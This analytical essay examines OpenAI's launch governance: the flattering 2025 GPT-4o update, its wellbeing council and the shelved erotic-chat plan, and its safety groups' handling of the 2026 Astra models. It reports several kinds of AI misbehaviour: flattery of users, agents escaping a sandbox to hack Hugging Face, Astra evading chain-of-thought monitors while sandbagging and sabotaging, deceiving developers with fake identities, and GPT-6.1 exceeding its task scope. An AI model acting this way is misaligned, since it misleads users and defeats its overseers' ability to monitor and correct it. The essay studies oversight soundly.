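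But the good results were weak evidence about flattery. The update trained the model to produce answers that users liked, and the A/B tests measured whether users liked them, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well at both. None of OpenAI's tests for new releases tracked sycophancy. The testers' judgement was therefore almost the only relevant evidence, but it conflicted with many favourable scores. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

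OpenAI also had reason not to count a higher rate of users returning daily as a benefit by itself. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The finding does not prove that heavy use was harmful, because lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more.

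Averages can also hide harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. That would be about seven people in a trial of 10,000. If the update made all seven worse, the average rating would barely change, but the same share of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users is more than 100,000 people.

OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before the launch. Its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's own researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a chatbot echoes the user, but the company had not made that work part of its launch reviews. Given the testers' unease, managers could have postponed the launch to measure the problem.

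OpenAI's safety framework did not help either. A little over a week before the update, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. The change probably made no difference to HH, since OpenAI's earlier persuasion tests had measured changes in political opinion, not flattery.

### Five days in April

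OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential".

The testers' warning had not persuaded OpenAI to act, but by Sunday, after public complaints and two days of monitoring, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

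The rollback removed the worst version but left hundreds of millions of people with another flattering one, which OpenAI called "more balanced". This version, known internally as GG, dated from late March, and Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. As early as March, he and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

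### New rules for launches, and whether OpenAI has used them

In its 2 May account OpenAI promised several changes to its reviews:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat problems with hallucination (making things up), deception, reliability or personality as grounds to block it. This would apply even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
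- Spot checks and hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Launch reviews would include tests for sycophancy, and OpenAI would improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- Some models would go through an extra "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try them before launch and give feedback.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

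The promise to block launches addresses the April mistake most directly, since under it the testers' doubts could have been enough to stop HH. But it does not give the testers a veto. OpenAI did not say who would approve a model's behaviour or whether product managers could overrule them.

There is good evidence that the product improved. OpenAI says it adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. A team from Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems. These changes followed a public scandal and reports of users in crisis, so they are weak evidence that testers had gained influence.

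The pressure to please users continued. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. In December Altman called for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT, according to the article that Low reprinted. That month executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2, although the article does not say that their concern was safety. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

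The best evidence that OpenAI had kept its promise would be an update that users liked in trials but the company withheld because testers had doubts. OpenAI scrapped a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 over researchers' safety concerns, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026), a roundup of press coverage. The public might never learn of a routine personality update that failed review.

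In a lawsuit announced on 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Later that month, 42 state attorneys general demanded the company's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Investigators could learn from those records what the Model Behavior team wrote about HH and who read it before the launch.

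## OpenAI's wellbeing council and the plan for erotic chat

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts on wellbeing, and Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon offer erotica to adults. When OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, its members reportedly all objected, but the company kept working on the feature. In March it shelved the plan indefinitely, after trouble with its age checks and complaints from staff and investors. The council probably added to the pressure, but OpenAI would likely have shelved the feature even without the council's objections.

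### Eight advisers and their role

According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the council would advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. OpenAI planned regular check-ins and recurring meetings on subjects such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations, but it wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". Unlike Axon, which had promised to discuss any ethically troubling product with its board before launch, OpenAI made no such promise in the announcement, so it could release a feature without consulting the council and break no commitment.

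Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists eight council members, with backgrounds in psychology, psychiatry, child development and human-computer interaction. David Bickham of Boston Children's Hospital studies how social media affects young people's mental health. Mathilde Cerioli works on AI and children's emotional development, and David Mohr of Northwestern University studies how technology can help treat depression and anxiety. The other five are Munmun De Choudhury, Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, Sara Johansen, Andrew Przybylski and Robert Ross, a public health expert whom OpenAI had previously chosen for another role.

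None of the council's members specialized in suicide prevention, as Ars Technica pointed out in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. This was a surprising gap for a company whose chatbot some families blamed for their children's deaths. However, OpenAI also consulted a separate network of clinicians that covered crisis intervention.

The members later agreed in opposing erotica, even though they did not object in principle to emotional attachment to chatbots. De Choudhury had told Ars Technica that for people without human connection, a one-sided bond with a machine "can be better than not having any connection at all".

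OpenAI had informally consulted many of the council's members earlier in 2025, while it was developing parental controls. The company says they helped it choose which controls to build first and made the messages that warn parents about a distressed teenager more caring in tone. By this account, they advised on the details of a feature that OpenAI already wanted to release.

### Altman's announcement

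OpenAI had been considering erotica since at least May 2024, when it said it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow "not safe for work" material in age-appropriate contexts, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2024). Joanne Jang, who helped write OpenAI's document on the subject, said this did not mean the company was trying to create AI pornography. In August 2025 Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI had resisted the temptation to add a "sex bot avatar", which would "juice growth", according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*, published two months later.

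Altman argued in his October post that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many others. eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* quotes him as saying that OpenAI could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". He said verified adults would get access to erotica in December.

Altman published his post without warning employees, only hours after OpenAI introduced the wellbeing council. The timing frustrated some of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a March 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation. The council had held its first session the previous week. OpenAI's account of that session does not mention erotica.

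Critics of the plan included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). He compared the policy to film ratings, which keep children out of some films that adults can watch, and said ChatGPT would still treat users in a mental health crisis differently. The comparison is a reasonable answer to worries about children if the age check works, but a weaker one to worries about dependence, because ChatGPT can reply to users and remember them in ways a film cannot.

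### The January briefing

OpenAI first delayed the feature before the council reportedly objected. On 11 December, Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told reporters she expected "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026. She said OpenAI first wanted to get better at predicting users' ages (Peters, 2025, *ChatGPT’s ‘adult mode’ is expected to debut in Q1 2026*).

Details of the council's January briefing come from a single Wall Street Journal report. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that all eight members warned against the feature. They thought it could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly find a way to use it. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

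It is less clear when the council learned of OpenAI's decision. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, reports that the members were "furious" and objected after hearing of the decision to proceed. The Decoder writes that the company had already told them it would go ahead despite their concerns. In both versions, OpenAI informed its advisers of a decision rather than asking them to help make it. It was entitled to override them, just as Zuckerberg was entitled to allow surgery filters despite outside experts' concerns.

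OpenAI limited the planned feature to text, with no erotic images, audio or video. That would have been a meaningful restriction, but none of the reports attributes it to the council.

Some employees similarly feared that the feature would encourage compulsive use, lead users towards increasingly extreme material, and displace their real relationships.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, had also opposed the feature. OpenAI dismissed her in early January after a leave of absence. The company says she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. Beiermeister told the Wall Street Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false", a statement also quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination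 Against Her Male Colleague*.

The timing is compatible with retaliation but does not prove it, because an executive who opposes a product can also face an unrelated complaint. To tell, outsiders would need to see the complaint, the company's investigation of it, and how OpenAI treated similar cases. Whatever the reason, the dismissal removed a senior critic of adult mode in the same month that the council objected, and it may have made other employees more careful about what they said.

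### How many minors might have got access

The council's concern about minors depended heavily on OpenAI's age-prediction software. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (20 January 2026) explains that a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, and the times of day when it is active. If the model is unsure, ChatGPT applies the restrictions for teenagers. An adult wrongly treated as a minor can restore full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company.

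OpenAI did not publish an error rate. The Wall Street Journal reported that at one point the system took about 12% of minors for adults, and that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. Multiplying the two gives the scale of the problem:

100 million × 0.12 = 12 million minors a week

This estimate of how many minors could have passed the age check assumes that the error rate OpenAI measured would hold across all 100 million. It also assumes that the rate would stay at 12% until launch, although OpenAI was still trying to improve the system, and that age prediction would be the only barrier. Altman had promised erotica for "verified adults", which could mean a further check, but The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) says OpenAI's approach relied on prediction instead of hard identity checks.

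The figure of 12 million describes how many minors a week could have accessed erotic chat, a feature that never launched. Not all of them would have looked for erotica. If one in ten had, the number would be 1.2 million a week. Da Costa's *OpenAI’s X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt* omits this distinction when it lists among its main points that age verification "fails for 12 million minors".

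Later reports gave a slightly different error rate. The Next Web puts it at about 10% and interprets this as one in ten users, adults included, which would be a different measurement from the 12% figure. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in March, so a 10% error rate would mean 90 million mistakes. If the system misclassified adults and minors at the same rate, it would wrongly admit 10 million minors and restrict 80 million adults. But if nearly all the mistakes involved adults, very few minors would get through. An overall error rate doesn't show how many mistakes involve minors, so the 12% figure is more useful for judging the danger to them.

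OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would be foolproof. Both points may be true. With 100 million underage users, misclassifying even 1% as adults would admit a million minors. OpenAI could admit fewer by treating more doubtful accounts as underage, but then more adults would have to prove their age. Some minors would almost certainly get in, as the council warned, so the disagreement was over how many would be acceptable.

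### From delay to shelving

In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode again. A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users", such as improving ChatGPT's intelligence and personality, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. The company still intended to release it. After the Wall Street Journal published its investigation in mid-March, Futurism wrote that OpenAI hoped to launch in about a month, although The Decoder described the postponement as indefinite.

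On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The company told the newspaper that it would first do long-term research on how erotic conversations and emotional bonds with a chatbot affect people. The next day, a spokesperson told AFP that the company had "nothing further to add", according to Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

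The Financial Times also described a technical problem that earlier coverage had only touched on. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers struggled to reverse this reliably. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios, including bestiality and incest, which were hard to filter out.

### Which pressure stopped the feature

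OpenAI's turn towards business products is a strong candidate for why it shelved adult mode, partly because the turn began early. In December, Altman declared a "code red" and told teams to prioritise the core of ChatGPT through the first quarter, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back 'Adult Mode' Rollout*. In the week it shelved adult mode, OpenAI also announced the end of its video app, Sora, and scaled back a shopping feature. The wellbeing council's objection to erotica cannot explain the shopping cutback. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) presented all three moves as preparation for selling shares to the public. Gus Hurwitz, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios he would first look at the decision as "simply a pure business decision".

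A change of priorities does not fully explain the decision either. If OpenAI had only lacked time, it could have postponed the feature again, as it had just done. Instead, it said it needed to know more about the effects on users. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that the earlier delays came while the company was debating whether to release the feature at all.

The failures of the age check clearly caused some of the delay, since Simo gave age prediction as a condition for launch in December. They are less convincing as the only reason for shelving the plan, because OpenAI could have demanded proof of identity from anyone who wanted erotica, though this would have annoyed users and meant collecting sensitive data. Even then, it would have had to stop the models from producing illegal scenarios.

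Investors may also have swayed OpenAI's decision. Two people told the Financial Times that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". The investors had seen the risks at a competitor, xAI, whose chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of children, as Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) notes. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive, while Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* treats investors and internal resistance as jointly decisive. The reports do not date the investors' complaints, so it is unclear whether OpenAI changed course soon after receiving them.

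Some OpenAI staff shared the council's fears for users, while others asked how erotica fitted the company's mission of making AI that benefits humanity. Staff had more chances than the council to raise their concerns because they worked on the product or alongside people who did. But OpenAI continued with the plan despite their concerns too, at least until March.

The company also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. That same week, it listed the lawsuits among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. The US Federal Trade Commission was also examining how chatbots affect children. An erotic mode could have led to more lawsuits, and the council's warning could have made them harder to defend against, because a bereaved family could argue that OpenAI's own experts had told it of the danger. None of the reports says that OpenAI's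 lawyers raised this risk.

The council's private objection was not enough to stop the plan, since OpenAI heard it in January and was still planning a launch in March. The council also cannot have caused the first delay, which came a month before the briefing. The best evidence for its influence is that OpenAI eventually gave research on emotional attachment as its reason, and such research would address the council's main worry. The Financial Times, quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, described growing resistance over unhealthy attachments and the exposure of minors. Those were the council's two objections, but employees had raised the concern about attachment too, and OpenAI had known about the age problem since at least December.

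The council may have had more influence once its objection became public. OpenAI shelved the feature less than two weeks after newspapers printed the phrase "sexy suicide coach", which would have given investors worried about the company's reputation good reason to worry more. Similarly, Axon ignored its board's private vote but paused its drone when members resigned publicly. This explanation fits the dates, but no source has confirmed it, and the closure of Sora in the same week fits a purely commercial explanation equally well.

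These pressures also reinforced each other. Investors cared about the age check partly because a failure could bring lawsuits and bad publicity, and the council's warning made both more likely to do lasting damage. The decision to stop the feature may therefore have had no single cause. Without the council, OpenAI would still have had an unreliable age check, models that produced illegal material, unhappy investors and a reason to concentrate on business customers. These were probably enough to stop the launch in March, although the council may have made OpenAI more willing to commit to research before trying again.

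Comparing launch plans from before and after the January briefing could test this judgement. So could notes from the March decision, which might record whether executives discussed the council.

### The feature and the council since March

OpenAI shelved the erotic chat feature but did not rule it out. On 6 September 2026 the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica wrote that the feature had no launch date yet and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content (Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026)).

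In August OpenAI began introducing a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers and said it would try to enrol all young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*), which still required it to identify them. In October the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the new version and found that its safeguards did not work as promised (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Recognising a teenager's account is of little use if the protections fail, so the council's concern about minors would still apply if OpenAI revived the erotica plan.

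The council also kept working on less contentious projects. In early 2026, some members reviewed a guide for families on teenagers' use of AI, according to OpenAI's contribution to Better Internet for Kids' *About our SID activities*. By June, OpenAI's page about the council listed only six of the original eight members, omitting Johansen and Przybylski.

Johansen had joined the company by August. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) lists her as head of mental health and wellbeing product policy. She can probably see more of OpenAI's plans, and earlier, than she could as a council member. But she now depends on the company for her salary, and OpenAI can dismiss an employee, as it did Beiermeister, much more easily than it can silence an outside critic.

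That announcement does not mention the council, although it describes work with more than 260 mental health experts. In September OpenAI released a test, developed with more than 80 licensed specialists, of how well AI models handle conversations about mental health (OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026)). Such a test could give advisers' concerns more weight in a launch review, because executives would see a score alongside the figures on user growth. The test would need to cover long romantic or sexual relationships with a chatbot to answer the question the council raised in January.

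## OpenAI's safety groups and the Astra models

OpenAI's wellbeing council had no formal part in deciding whether to release erotic chat, but two other bodies do have formal roles in releasing the company's most powerful models. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends whether to launch, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can delay a release. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra because of its hacking ability. It released the model in September with restrictions, and later that month cancelled the next version, which was more prone to deception and unauthorised actions. Safety tests clearly affected these decisions, but it is much less clear that either body did, because OpenAI mentions neither in its announcements about Astra.

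### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework leaves launch decisions to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. Altman can choose the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), reject their advice and replace them within a year. The board can reverse his decisions.

The SAG does have some authority of its own. It decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. Such a rule would have helped in the 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. The SAG also approves the threat models, which describe how an AI system could cause severe harm and which OpenAI uses to set its capability thresholds. Its members can do this work before a finished product has a launch date, so they face less pressure to give a convenient answer.

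If leadership overrode the SAG, some employees could find out. OpenAI promises to document the reports the SAG receives, along with the SAG's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. For major launches, OpenAI promises to explain publicly why it went ahead, but it doesn't promise to publish the SAG's recommendation.

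The 2025 rules apparently still applied when OpenAI made its decisions about Astra. In May 2026 OpenAI referred readers of its Frontier Governance Framework to the same appendix for details of how it governs launches. OpenAI (2026) also described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company had decided to rewrite its rules, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. On 28 September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

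The SAG also depends on the staff who run the tests. In 2024 that was the Preparedness team, which ran the hurried tests of GPT-4o. In May 2026 OpenAI still listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to its governance framework. Breaking up such a team can affect the evidence the SAG receives, even though the SAG's formal powers stay the same. The tests need not suffer if the same people continue them elsewhere in the company. But if the testers report to managers who want to launch the model, the SAG's report on each model will come from people with a reason to play down bad results.

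### How the Safety and Security Committee became independent

OpenAI's board founded the SSC on 28 May 2024, about six months after it dismissed Altman and he returned. Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees also joined, including the head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The committee could make recommendations to the full board. Altman and his subordinates would thus have helped judge the safety of models he wanted to release.

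The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. One result was a change to the committee itself, which OpenAI announced on 16 September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had joined in June. Altman and the employees were no longer listed as members. OpenAI said its leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a launch until the company had addressed its concerns.

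In the same announcement, OpenAI said the SSC had reviewed the safety criteria and test results for o1, the reasoning model whose release some staff had opposed that month. OpenAI described the committee's independence as a future change, so the review seems to have taken place before it. That makes the review weak evidence of what the independent committee would do. OpenAI did not report that the committee had asked for any changes.

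OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's position more important. Shortly after them, Fortune (2025) published a November 2025 Associated Press interview in which he said the committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues". The article gave a chatbot that damages people's mental health as an example. This scope is much wider than the Preparedness Framework's. The committee could have considered both the flattering GPT-4o update and the plan for erotic chat, although neither would have triggered a SAG review.

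Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it has ever used its power. The committee could also influence releases without voting to delay them, if executives fix problems early because they expect it to object.

The committee's members are part-time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. OpenAI's directors had the same difficulty with Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. OpenAI partly addressed this in its 2024 reforms by promising the committee regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. The committee can use this contact to check a briefing from Altman against the views of people closer to the tests, if those people feel free to disagree with him.

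### The August finding about Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra, which was still in development, was not involved, but the research restrictions OpenAI imposed in response also affected it. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then examined each type of work to decide whether it could safely resume.

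Weeks later, on the night of 6 August, OpenAI separately concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical is the higher of the framework's two thresholds. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High", the lower threshold.

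OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, such as isolated testing environments and restricted network access. It added monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. It also said it would let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had voluntarily told the US government of its plans, which suggests officials had not ordered the delay.

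OpenAI attributed the finding to internal evaluations and "expert assessments", without naming the experts or the person who ordered the pause. The announcement doesn't mention the SAG or the SSC, but the SAG was probably involved, because the framework makes it responsible for reviewing such evidence. The framework also includes a fast-track procedure for urgent reviews, which would fit an assessment that took only a few days.

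It is debatable whether a partial pause complied with the framework. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, but it describes such measures in detail only for High models. OpenAI could plausibly argue that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, only failed to rule it out, and that the stricter controls it announced on 7 August supplied the missing standard, so work that met them could continue. But a member of the SAG could reasonably have argued for stopping all work on Astra until the group had examined the new standard, and the public does not know whether any member did.

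### What OpenAI paused, and who could stop a training run

On 18 August, OpenAI gave more detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while staff strengthened the research environments and attacked them to look for weaknesses. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was also moving resources towards safety.

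OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run or every use of a model with tools. It had concentrated on the internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems for investigation. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by about 20%.

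The new system also gave some employees the power to stop work. If the monitors detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The SAG has no comparable power over launches, because it has to persuade leadership that a model is too dangerous to release. The new system covers training and testing inside the company, so it cannot prevent a launch directly, but it can delay the work that a launch depends on.

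OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting the new security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. The company did not say who had approved the restart or whether the SAG had reviewed the new requirements. The run was for future versions of Astra, and the framework requires safeguards for Critical models even during development, so a review would have been appropriate well before anyone proposed a launch.

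### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known software flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In a separate assessment by experts, it built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

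OpenAI also announced that its safeguards were good enough for a release. They had to protect against criminals using Astra for an attack and against Astra taking harmful actions on its own. When tested with requests designed to trick them into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI relied on further protections, including automated filters and account monitoring, to catch the requests Astra did not refuse.

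To test the second danger, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents had broken out. It checked whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model to date".

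OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities at first. Fortune (2026) reported that the early group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. It planned to give more defenders access through its Daybreak Blue programme once it was confident in the safeguards.

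These restrictions are good evidence that the safety framework affected the launch. The framework suggests "trust-based access" as one safeguard for dangerous models, meaning that a company gives a model's riskier abilities only to people it has reason to trust. OpenAI used this safeguard for the ability that had crossed the threshold. It accepted a commercial cost, since it warned ordinary users that the new protections would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

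The evidence that the framework changed the release date is weaker. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the launch was some weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company then took extra time to make sure the launch was safe. The pause after the break-in would have delayed Astra even if the model had been poor at hacking. OpenAI has not said how much of the delay came from the break-in and how much from the Critical finding.

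OpenAI's statement of 1 September did not name the person who accepted the residual risk. In it, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the test the SAG applies under the framework. The SAG therefore probably assessed Astra, but leadership is allowed to reach that conclusion without the group. Neither the announcement nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the launch, mentions the SAG or the SSC. OpenAI was more open about GPT-4o in 2024, when it published the SAG's recommended risk ratings.

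It is also unclear whether OpenAI consulted its newest group of outside experts. In December 2025, the company announced plans for a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). A model that can attack well-protected systems is an obvious subject for such a council, but OpenAI did not mention the council in either of these September announcements.

### Doubts about the September decision

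When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it disclosed a weakness in one of its main safeguards. The company's monitors rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Astra could control that text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

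The company argued for launching anyway because the model had evaded monitors mainly when told to, and because it broke security rules less often than its predecessor. Monitoring was only a second layer of protection in case the model misbehaved. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the two layers failing independently. A model that had learned to pursue forbidden goals might also have an incentive to hide its reasoning, so both layers could fail together. The SAG was well placed to examine this problem because its job is to judge whether the safeguards as a whole are sufficient.

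Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The revision clarified how the test based on the Hugging Face attack related to the model's training, and added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not prove that a model is reliable in other settings. These qualifications would have been useful to people who read the card on launch day, and the public does not know whether the people who approved the release had already heard them.

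Later testing made the warning look justified. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model created fake identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret. But Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, pointed out that the model had also attacked targets it had said were real.

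OpenAI and the institute tested different situations, so the institute's results do not show that OpenAI's own tests were wrong. OpenAI had checked whether Astra would repeat a type of attack the company already knew about, and Astra did not. The institute found other types of attack. An adviser who asked for a wider range of tests before the launch might have discovered these attacks, but would probably have delayed the release further.

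### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had scrapped the launch. OpenAI confirmed the same day that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done poorly in alignment tests. Jackson reports that it was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) also gives the model's failure to stay within the scope of its tasks as a reason.

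Jain is the only person Jackson connects with the decision, and it is unclear whether she made it, recommended it or only explained it. Under the framework, she could have made it herself only if Altman had designated her to decide. Otherwise, she would have needed agreement from him or another designated person. Jackson does not mention the SAG or the SSC, and calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" on OpenAI's part.

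The reported faults would have given the SAG strong grounds to object. When a model is as capable of hacking as Astra, OpenAI has to show that it will not cause severe harm on its own initiative. The framework suggests the company can do this by showing that the model has good values and does not deceive people, that it reliably follows instructions, that monitors would catch harmful actions in time, or that the model lacks the access it would need to carry them out. GPT-6.1's deception weakened the case for good values, and its habit of exceeding its tasks weakened the case for following instructions. OpenAI would have had to rely more on monitoring, which GPT-6 Astra had already evaded in some tests.

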